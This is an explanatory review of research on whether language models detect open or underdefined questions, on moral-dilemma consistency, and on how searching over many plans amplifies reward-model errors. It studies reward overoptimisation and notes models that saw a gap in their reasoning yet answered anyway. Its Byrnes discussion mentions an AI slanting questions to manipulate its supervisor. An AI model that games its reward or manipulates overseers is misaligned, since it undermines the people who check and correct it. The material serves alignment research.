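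In one task the model received 150 comparisons among 100 items, such as "A is preferred to B". If A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C, so a chain of comparisons can settle a pair that the list never compares directly. If no chain connects two items, the question is open. The settled pairs required a chain of nine comparisons. The table gives the percentage of correct replies, first with an ordinary question and then with "not enough information" as one of the choices.

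| | Settled pairs: ordinary question | Settled pairs: option offered | Open pairs: ordinary question | Open pairs: option offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 23% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 10% | 97% | 100% |

When the option was offered, every model got all the open pairs right. A test with only open questions would not have shown that Gemini was the only model that could still recognise the settled pairs. Claude began to decline questions it had answered correctly before. GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b had been getting open pairs right because they stopped searching too soon and said that no chain existed. Both can follow short chains, since all four models were right every time with three comparisons.

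Explicit warnings had a similar effect in the task with bundles. Without any hint, GPT-5.2 answered 100% of the settled questions correctly and 0% of the open ones. After a general warning that preferences may not entail an answer, it got 80% of the open questions right but only 43% of the settled ones. After a more specific warning that named the structure of the problem, it got 27% and 73% right, respectively. When "not enough information" was simply one of the multiple-choice options, the model never chose it for an open question.

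Worked examples came closer to a real improvement, at least for gpt-oss-120b. After seeing a few questions whose answer was "cannot be determined", it got 83% of the open bundle questions right and still answered 97% of the settled ones. But the models generalized narrowly from the examples. When asked about an item the person had never ranked, Claude, Gemini and gpt-oss-120b detected the gap in 83% to 97% of cases if the examples showed unranked items, but in none if the examples showed bundles. A developer can only provide matching examples for kinds of gap that someone has already thought of, so this method is least useful for situations as new as the brain-tissue teddy bears.

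More reasoning does not seem to help. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025), cited by Hosseini and colleagues, tested language models on unanswerable questions. It found that abstention remained an unsolved problem for the leading models, and that training a model to reason could make it worse at abstaining. This fits the finding that models trained on checkable problems were poor at forecasting disagreement between annotators. Hosseini and colleagues also let models write and run programs. This removed the errors that came from long lists, but the models answered every open bundle question wrong because they had written their lexicographic rule into the code.

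### Moral dilemmas and boundary mass

Earlier language models were less decisive about moral questions. In 2023, Scherrer and colleagues published MoralChoice, a set of dilemmas that includes 680 ambiguous ones. Each ambiguous dilemma sets a rule such as "Do not kill" against a reason to break it. Models at the time were often uncertain about which action to choose.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on 302 of these dilemmas in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The model must either kill him or refuse. They asked each question in three forms, with the actions in both orders, and repeated each version ten times. From these 60 answers they estimated p, the probability that the model breaks the rule. The median p was below 0.5 for 19 of the 22 models, and most developers' newer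 models tended to fall below 0.25. These newer models followed the rule with little variation, even though researchers wrote the dilemmas to be ambiguous.

The paper measures closeness to an even split with a quantity called boundary mass. For N dilemmas and a margin δ,

BM_δ = (number of dilemmas with |p − 0.5| ≤ δ) / N.

Suppose a model's probabilities on four dilemmas are 0.05, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.90. With δ = 0.1, only the third counts, so the boundary mass is 25%. A model that always followed the rule would have a boundary mass of zero.

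To compare models with people, Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. They put each dilemma into one of three categories, according to whether the share choosing to break the rule was above 0.6, below 0.4 or in between. The middle category contains the dilemmas that boundary mass counts when δ is 0.1. They then checked how often a model's probability fell into the same category as the people's. These are the results for the best-aligned model from each of six developers:

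| Model | Dilemmas in the same category as people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45% |
| OpenHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B | 35% |

Guessing among the three categories would give 33% agreement on average, and with only 20 dilemmas, differences between models with similar scores mean little. The agreement figure also counts two kinds of failure together: a model may fail to hesitate where people are split, or it may firmly take the opposite side from most people, which has nothing to do with hesitation.

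Sauter and Schirmer also changed the dilemmas slightly. Some versions spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, others described the victims' suffering vividly, and others replaced strangers with the person's own family. All three changes made most models more likely to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. The shift was about as large for models that had firmly obeyed the rule as for those that had wavered, so a low boundary mass doesn't mean that a model's judgement will stay the same when the story changes.

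People also responded to the changes, most when family replaced strangers (an average shift of 12 points) and least when the benefit was spelled out (8 points). But most models responded most to the benefit. Across the 20 dilemmas, the correlation between a model's shifts and people's ranged from −0.12 to 0.61 for the six models in the table, depending on the model and the type of change. A developer who used a model's sensitivity to context as a warning sign would therefore often be warned about different cases from the ones where people waver.

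### Why an even split is not a report of no answer

Boundary mass is measured across many answers. Suppose a model chooses to kill the gang leader in 30 of 60 runs. Each run still ends with a definite choice, so a user who asks once, or a program that acts on the reply, can't tell that other runs end with the opposite choice. A model that reported having no answer could do so in all 60 runs, and its answers would then not vary.

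An even split can also have causes unrelated to the dilemma. If a model always picked whichever action came first, and researchers presented each order half the time, p would be exactly 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if the model followed one firm rule, such as "never kill", in half its runs and the opposite rule, such as "save the most lives", in the rest, or if it were simply indifferent. The average doesn't distinguish these cases. To detect a split between firm rules, researchers would have to group the answers by conversation and check whether runs that followed a rule in one dilemma also followed it in the next.

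In the kidney experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro had to choose between two 32-year-olds, one with one child and the other with two. It chose each of them half the time at the lowest randomness setting, and it chose the one with one child in 48% of 60 runs at the default setting. Even so, when "Flip a coin" was available, the model never chose it at the lowest setting, in this case or any other.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* also reports the reverse. When each case came in a fresh conversation, Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped the coin in two of the cases where the patients differed only in how much they drank. When it had to choose, at the same randomness setting, it named the same patient every time in all cases of that kind. The comparison is rough because the model could see its earlier answers in the forced choices. Still, variation between runs and an explicit statement of indecision evidently measure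 different things, so a developer who wants to use either as a detector has to check it separately against people's replies.

### Unable to see the gap, or unwilling to mention it?

A model may give a definite answer to an open question because it has not recognised that the question is open, because it has recognised this but answers anyway, or because nothing in the prompt suggested that it could decline. The remedy depends on the cause. It is easy to add an option to decline to the prompt, but a model that cannot recognise open questions needs a new ability.

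The clearest evidence that a missing option affects a model's answers comes from problems that have no solution. In one such problem, people who each own a house want to trade. The model must find an arrangement in which no group could trade their original houses among themselves and make at least one member better off and none worse off. If people like some houses equally, such an arrangement may not exist. Hosseini and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 problems with ten houses. When the prompt said that it could return an empty answer if there was no solution, the model solved all 30 solvable problems and correctly rejected 24 of the 30 unsolvable ones. When the prompt left out that sentence, the model never said that an unsolvable problem had no solution.

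GPT-5.2 could therefore recognise most of these gaps, but it reported them only when one sentence was added to the prompt. This pattern held across three kinds of problem and two sizes. The model rejected 109 of 180 unsolvable problems with the sentence and none without it. But some of these rejections did not show that it had recognised a gap. In one of the harder problems, pairing the members of two groups of 30, the model rejected 97% of the unsolvable instances but also failed to produce a usable pairing in 93% of the solvable ones, so it had apparently given up on nearly all of them.

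Ties in a list of preferences gave a similar result on a smaller scale. The question was whether a person's top three choices included one that was tied with another for third place. When the options were "yes", "no" and "uncertain", GPT-5.2 chose "uncertain" 63% of the time, Claude 40%, gpt-oss-120b 30% and Gemini never. Another version first asked for the top three and then allowed only "yes" or "no". At least 90% of each model's answers to that version were "yes", which hid the uncertainty that three of the models expressed when they had the option.

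The absence of an option cannot explain everything, because models ignored the coin in the kidney cases and "not enough information" in the bundle task. Hosseini and colleagues read the reasoning behind definite answers to open comparisons and found that models sometimes recognised the gap but answered anyway. In 40% of its definite answers, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that no chain connected the two items and then picked one, as Claude did in 13%. In another 30%, Gemini decided that the user must have made a typing error, so it had noticed a problem but still answered. The instructions may have encouraged this by asking for a one-word reply. Even so, these cases resemble what Christiano expected, a system that has the relevant information and does not act on it.

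For the bundles, the more likely explanation is that the models did not detect the gap. GPT-5.2 did not decline when it had an explicit option to, and worked examples raised its score on open questions only to 10%. When the models wrote programs for problems like the house trade, they often included a check for whether a solution existed, but they wrote no such check for bundles. Some gaps were much easier for them to detect than others. In the version about meals, GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b recognised the problem in a third to a half of cases when the question concerned a dish the person had never ranked. A model can detect that gap by looking for a missing word, but with the bundles every dish is on the list, and the model has to work out that the list implies no answer.

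Underdefined situations are more like the bundles. The owner of the dying dog can have all the facts, so searching for more would not help. The model would have to recognise that her values do not determine how to weigh them. The kidney cases suggest that models often fail to recognise this and instead rank the considerations in a fixed order.

Assistant training may have made models reluctant to express indecision, but these experiments can't confirm it because they don't compare models before and after that training. The idea is consistent with the earlier finding that assistant training made forecasts worse on divisive questions. In the kidney study, fewer than 4,000 human decisions were enough to make coin flips common, so it is easy to change how often a model hesitates. Getting it to hesitate in the right cases was much harder, and a developer who measured only the overall rate would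 not know whether it did.

Newer models have replaced all of those tested here and may recognise more gaps. A better experiment would examine the model's internal activations as well as its replies. Sauter and Schirmer found a direction in models' activations that governs how strongly context affects moral judgement, and they could make a model more or less sensitive to context by adjusting it. Researchers could look in the same way for a signal that separates open questions from settled ones, using only questions of both kinds that the model answered confidently. They would then have to test the signal on kinds of gap it was not fitted to, because worked examples had failed on new kinds of gap. If the signal still worked, developers could use it to detect gaps even when the model's reply showed no hesitation.

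## How reliable must detection be when an AI searches over many plans?

The experiments on hesitation gave models one question at a time. An AI that acts for someone may instead generate thousands of possible plans, score each with a reward model, discard those that a detector flags, and carry out the highest-scoring plan that remains. Even a detector that catches 95% of underdefined plans may not be reliable enough for this, because the plans it misses can be far more common among the top scorers than among passing plans in general.

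### One search over 10,000 plans

Suppose an AI considers 10,000 plans, and 100 of them lead to underdefined situations. The detector flags 95 of these and raises no false alarms, so 9,905 plans pass, including the 5 it missed. The reward model's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 for both kinds of plan. The standard deviation is 1 for plans that lead to well-defined situations and 3 for the rest, because the reward model is extrapolating on those and may score them far too high or far too low.

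If the AI carried out a passing plan at random, it would pick an underdefined one with a probability of 5 in 9,905, or 0.05%. If it picks the top plan, the five misses have to compete with the best of the 9,900 well-defined plans, which scores about 3.85 on average. For an underdefined plan, 3.85 is only 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, and each one exceeds it with a probability of about 10%. So

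P(at least one of the five comes out on top) ≈ 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

The search has made the error about 800 times more likely. The result depends heavily on the miss rate:

| Underdefined plans missed, out of 100 | Chance that the top passing plan is underdefined |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 87% |
| 100 (no detector) | over 99.9% |

It also depends on the size of the search. If 1% of plans are underdefined and the detector misses 5% of those, the chance is about 13% with 2,000 plans and 97% with 100,000. To keep the chance at 1%, the detector could miss only about one underdefined plan in 1,000 when the AI considers 10,000 plans, and about one in 7,000 when it considers 100,000. A detector that is reliable enough now may therefore become inadequate once cheaper computing lets the AI search more plans.

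These figures are invented, and the most important one is the wider spread for underdefined plans. If their standard deviation is 2, the chance falls from 41% to about 13%, and if it is 1, the chance is back to 0.05%. But the example also assumes that the detector's misses are unrelated to the scores. A detector built on the reward model's own features may fail on the same plans as the reward model, in which case the plans it misses would tend to be the overrated ones.

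### Why errors collect at the top

The example is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it to control things. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes several ways this happens. One is the optimizer's curse. When scores are noisy, the option with the highest score has probably been lucky, so its score is probably too high. Another is extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation leads outside the range where the score and the true value are correlated. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model trained on answers where the longer ones were always better. It would keep rewarding length after extra length had stopped helping.

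An AI can correct for the optimizer's curse if it knows how the errors are distributed. In the search above, the odds that a passing plan with score x is underdefined are

(5 / 9,900) · (1/3) · exp(4x²/9).

That probability is about 1% for a score of 3, 17% for 4 and 92% for 5, so a very high score is itself a warning. But using the formula requires knowing how widely scores vary among underdefined plans, and developers have few labelled examples of those. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system becomes more powerful.

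Tests on ordinary cases give little warning either. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a language model can give three answers:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Reward and acceptability have a correlation of 0.88 over the model's usual answers, so the reward looks reliable. If the system samples several answers and returns the one with the highest reward, average acceptability rises from 0.74 with one sample to 0.84 with four, because answer 1 usually wins. With 100 samples it drops to 0.47, because answer 3 will probably turn up and always wins when it does. Developers who tested the system with four samples would have concluded that more searching helps.

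A footnote in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives an example with the same structure as the search over plans. True values follow a standard normal distribution. The score is exact for true values outside the range from −1 to 1, and inside that range it has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. As the required score rises, nearly all the plans that reach it come from inside the range, so their true value cannot exceed 1 however hard the AI searches. (The footnote gives 0 as the limit of their average true value, but it seems to be 1.) The errors average zero at every true value, so an unbiased score does not prevent this problem.

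One remedy is to search less hard. Suppose the AI in the worked example chose at random from the top 1% of passing plans, which is 99 plans. At most 5 of these could be underdefined, so the chance of choosing one could not exceed about 5%, whatever the scores were. With the spreads assumed above, the chance would be about 1%. The chosen plan would also score lower, about 2.7 on average instead of 3.85.

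### Robots and mathematics answers

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured how harder search affects simulated robots. At every step, their planner tries 256 variations on a plan and favours those that a learned reward model scores highly, with a temperature setting controlling how strongly. In one task, a robot arm has to open a drawer. The reward model learned from one person's judgements of 300 pairs of video clips and predicted 97% of held-out judgements correctly. With gentle search the arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs, but with hard search it never did, and pulled at the air about 10 cm short of the handle. A policy that copied demonstrations opened the drawer every time.

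The person had answered "can't tell" for 55 of the 300 pairs. When the researchers put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, but it never did when they left out those 55 pairs and kept the rest in true order. The close pairs had a correct order that the person couldn't see. A developer who treats every "can't tell" as a sign that values are no longer well defined would therefore discard information that the planner needs.

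Accuracy on held-out judgements did not predict which reward models would fail. One model got 88% of them right, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with the true outcomes of the plans the planner was considering. Bakshi and Bose conclude that a scorer can be checked only where it will be optimised. The same should hold for a detector of underdefined situations, so developers would have to test it on the plans that win searches. A person also cannot reveal a mistake that the reward model learned from them. When the person whose judgements trained the model also made the 100 fresh comparisons that set the strength of the search, the arm opened the drawer in 5 of 10 runs. It opened the drawer in all 10 when the other author made the comparisons.

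Their theory shows how fast the safety margin shrinks. Let σ be the spread of the reward model's errors over N plans, and suppose the planner picks at random among the k plans with the highest scores. Then

true gain ≥ apparent gain − σ · √(N/k − 1).

If 256 plans have scores with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.2, the best plan appears to gain about 2.8. But the last term is 0.2 × 16 = 3.2, so the planner may end up worse off than if it had not searched. The best 64 plans appear to gain only 1.3 on average, but the last term is then 0.35, so the gain is guaranteed to be more than 0.9.

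A planner can also lower the scores of unfamiliar options. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model produce up to 512 answers to each problem, from which a reward model picked one. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When it predicted them poorly for an answer, they treated that answer as unfamiliar and lowered its score. On school mathematics problems, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512.

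Accuracy depended on the strength of the penalty. In a separate comparison with 512 answers, it rose from 71.2% with no penalty to 81.0% with a penalty weight of 0.8. It fell slightly, to 79.8%, when the system ignored the reward and chose the most typical answer. Yu and colleagues criticise an earlier, stricter method for ruling out better answers that are only slightly unusual.

All these experiments had a correct answer or a true score to measure against. They show that search selects for a reward model's errors, as the worked example assumes with its wider spread, but nobody has measured that spread for situations that people cannot judge. Penalising unfamiliarity would also not help with a plan that is described in familiar terms but whose value is poorly defined.

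### Avoiding ambiguous situations by default

Armstrong's default penalty is meant for an AI that can choose which situations to bring about. In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, he suggests that robots without consciousness are better than willing slaves, and that meat grown in a vat is better than livestock bred to want to be eaten. When the usual connotations of a preference no longer occur together, the preference usually gets weaker, so an AI that only added up existing preferences would have little reason to avoid such situations. The penalty gives the AI a reason to avoid them, though Armstrong admits that it partly overrides the person, who may have no preference for avoiding them.

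A commenter argued that an AI that maximises value should guess low when it is unsure how good a situation is, because it will bring about a situation it greatly overrates but will only miss an opportunity if it underrates one.

Armstrong lets other considerations outweigh the penalty on flagged plans, and a search is good at finding plans where they do. In the worked example, the best of the 95 flagged plans scores about 7.5, compared with 3.85 for the best well-defined plan, so it would usually still win if the penalty were less than about 3.6 points. With 100,000 plans, the gap grows to about 5.3 points. A fixed penalty therefore becomes less effective as the search gets larger. Rejecting flagged plans outright avoids this problem, but neither method affects plans that the detector missed.

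*Goodhart: Endgame*, by the AI alignment writer Charlie Steiner, recommends a similar policy from a different premise. Steiner denies that people have one set of true values for an AI to find. Several models of a person's preferences can fit the same behaviour, and in strange enough situations these models contradict each other. He doesn't think an AI would find a hidden paradise there by following any one of them. In his view, the notion of human preferences itself breaks down in such situations, so an AI should be conservative about pushing the world towards them.

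In the discussion below the post, a commenter suggested teaching the AI people's meta-preferences, their preferences about how to treat their own preferences. Steiner replied that wanting to avoid strange situations is a meta-preference, so an AI that learned meta-preferences well could be expected to learn this one. The commenter had also said that people trust their own future judgement in strange situations because they have no alternative. Steiner disagreed, saying he would not trust his own verdict on a situation chosen because his verdict on it would be odd. He would want a trustworthy AI to look at such a situation and not go there.

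The commenter pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past, especially if people want AIs to invent new technology. The two agreed that situations selected to produce strange verdicts are a serious problem. This is the selection effect from the worked example, applied to a person's judgement instead of a reward model's. But an AI can avoid these situations only if it has a familiar option. Steiner concedes that limits on large effects can have serious drawbacks if people want to change the world a great deal.

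### Rejecting plans, waiting and asking

Armstrong raised a case of this kind with Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, in a forum discussion. He asked what an AI should do if it knows that its actions will decide which of two new AI designs people deploy, and both designs would push the world into unfamiliar situations.

Byrnes proposed a procedure, which he described as not yet thought through:

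1. The AI checks each plan against a list of warning descriptions, such as "I'm causing destruction" or "the supervisor wouldn't like this". "Pushing the world into uncharted territory" could be one of them. A plan is acceptable only if it matches each description by less than 1%.
2. If no plan is acceptable, the AI does nothing.
3. It is also motivated to find out whether a rejected plan is acceptable after all, mainly by asking its supervisor.

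Suppose an AI finds a plan that would solve global warming but also matches its concept of "uncharted territory". It wants to solve global warming but is averse to uncharted territory, so it asks for guidance.

The third step is meant to prevent paralysis, since an AI that only rejected plans might never act. But an AI seeking approval for a plan could slant its questions, and even the order of two questions can change an answer. Byrnes therefore would not let the part of the AI that has goals choose the words. Instead, the AI would press a button that sends the supervisor a record of its internal state, and the supervisor would examine the record with software tools and adjust the AI's motivation directly. This would prevent the AI from manipulating the supervisor through wording, although its earlier thoughts would still influence the record. The supervisor may also have no answer. Another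 participant suggested that if replies depend on the order of the questions, the AI should ask people how they want to be asked, and if that fails too, pick at random or take an average. That is reasonable for a few companion toys, but much less so for deploying a new kind of AI.

One participant also objected that a search for plans that satisfy the written criteria will find some that violate something nobody wrote down. If one plan in 10,000 does this, a person who thinks of ten plans has a 0.1% chance of thinking of one, while a search over a million plans will find about 100. The participant concluded that the criteria are useful only if the AI's ideas come from something other than such a search, for example a process that already resembles human thinking, because the criteria then have to catch only occasional bad ideas.

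Doing nothing isn't always neutral either. If the AI in Armstrong's case stays idle, people will still deploy one of the two designs. Byrnes accepts that his default suits only some jobs, and he leaves it to people to keep such an AI out of jobs where inaction is dangerous, such as driving or running the electric grid. When there is time, the AI can describe both designs to its supervisor and leave the choice to them, so that it influences the choice only through how it describes them.

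### When each step looks familiar

A detector that checks plans one at a time can also miss gradual change. If it flags any plan that moves the world more than 1 unit from its present state, on some scale of strangeness, then fifty plans that each move it 0.2 units will all pass and leave the world 10 units away. A toy company might first sell bears that talk, then use a few cultured nerve cells as touch sensors, then add more cells each year because customers like the results. The first bear that might be able to suffer would hardly differ from the previous year's model, so the detector could let it pass.

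The drawer experiment gives a small physical example of this drift. With one reward model, the robot arm lifted its hand into a part of the workspace that the training data never covered and stayed there, even though every plan had begun as a variation on a policy that opened the drawer. Such drift can happen without anyone intending it, because if an AI searches over sequences of actions and the detector blocks large steps, the remaining high-scoring sequences will be those made up of small steps.

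Small risks also add up. If each step has a 1% chance of leaving the defined range unnoticed, the chance that this happens at least once in 100 steps is 63%.

If the detector measured from the starting point instead, it would raise an alarm at the sixth step of 0.2 units. But a fixed reference point would also cause it to flag changes that people welcome. For example, a detector that used the sexual norms of a century ago as its reference point would flag much of ordinary life today.

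This is harder because whether a situation is underdefined depends on a person's current values, which may change along with the toys. People who have lived with last year's bear may have a settled view of this year's. A detector that consulted them at every stage could be right each time and never raise an alarm, even though they would have had no answer if someone had described the final bear to them at the start. To catch this, the AI would have to predict where the series leads and ask about the end point before taking the first step. Where it can't predict that far, it could stop for a review whenever the total change passed a limit. People could then accept the change and reset the limit, but the steps so far would already have influenced their judgment.

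### What a false alarm costs

No detector avoids both errors, so designers have to decide how easily it should raise an alarm. Let p be the probability that a plan is underdefined, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Going ahead has an expected cost of pM, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Stopping is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M).

If a miss costs 10 points and an unnecessary question to a person costs 0.1, the AI should stop whenever p exceeds about 1%.

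When a plan has won a search, p must account for that selection. In the worked example, p reaches 1% for a passing plan at a score of about 3, and the winner of a search over 10,000 plans almost always scores higher. The AI should therefore ask about every winner, even though the detector has passed it, or settle for a plan that scores just below 3.

Search also changes which detector is better. Suppose one setting misses 5 of the 100 underdefined plans and wrongly flags 5% of the well-defined ones. A more sensitive setting misses 1 and wrongly flags 30%. Compare an AI that considers a single ordinary plan, and asks a person after an alarm, with one that searches 10,000 plans and simply moves on to the best plan without an alarm:

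| Expected cost, in points | Misses 5%, wrongly flags 5% | Misses 1%, wrongly flags 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary plan | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| Best of 10,000 plans | 4.1 | 1.1 |

For a single plan, the less sensitive setting has about a third of the expected loss, because most plans are fine and the more sensitive setting asks more unnecessary questions. When the AI searches over many plans, the more sensitive setting does better. It discards 30% of the well-defined plans, but this lowers the best remaining score by only about 0.09 points, since other plans are nearly always almost as good. It also reduces the chance of carrying out an underdefined plan from 41% to 11%.

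This assumes that false alarms are equally likely for good and mediocre plans. If the best plans are good because they are new, a sensitive detector will remove those plans in particular. In another of Bakshi and Bose's tasks, a robot arm had to open a window. Most of the states it passed through lay outside the training data, yet hard search raised the true score from 295 to between 375 and 392, and the cautious method that worked best on the drawer lost some of this gain. The harm from stopping also varies with the situation. On an ordinary morning, the care-home robot can wait for a carer's answer with little harm, but if there is smoke in the corridor, F may be as large as M, and the robot should stop only if p is above one half.
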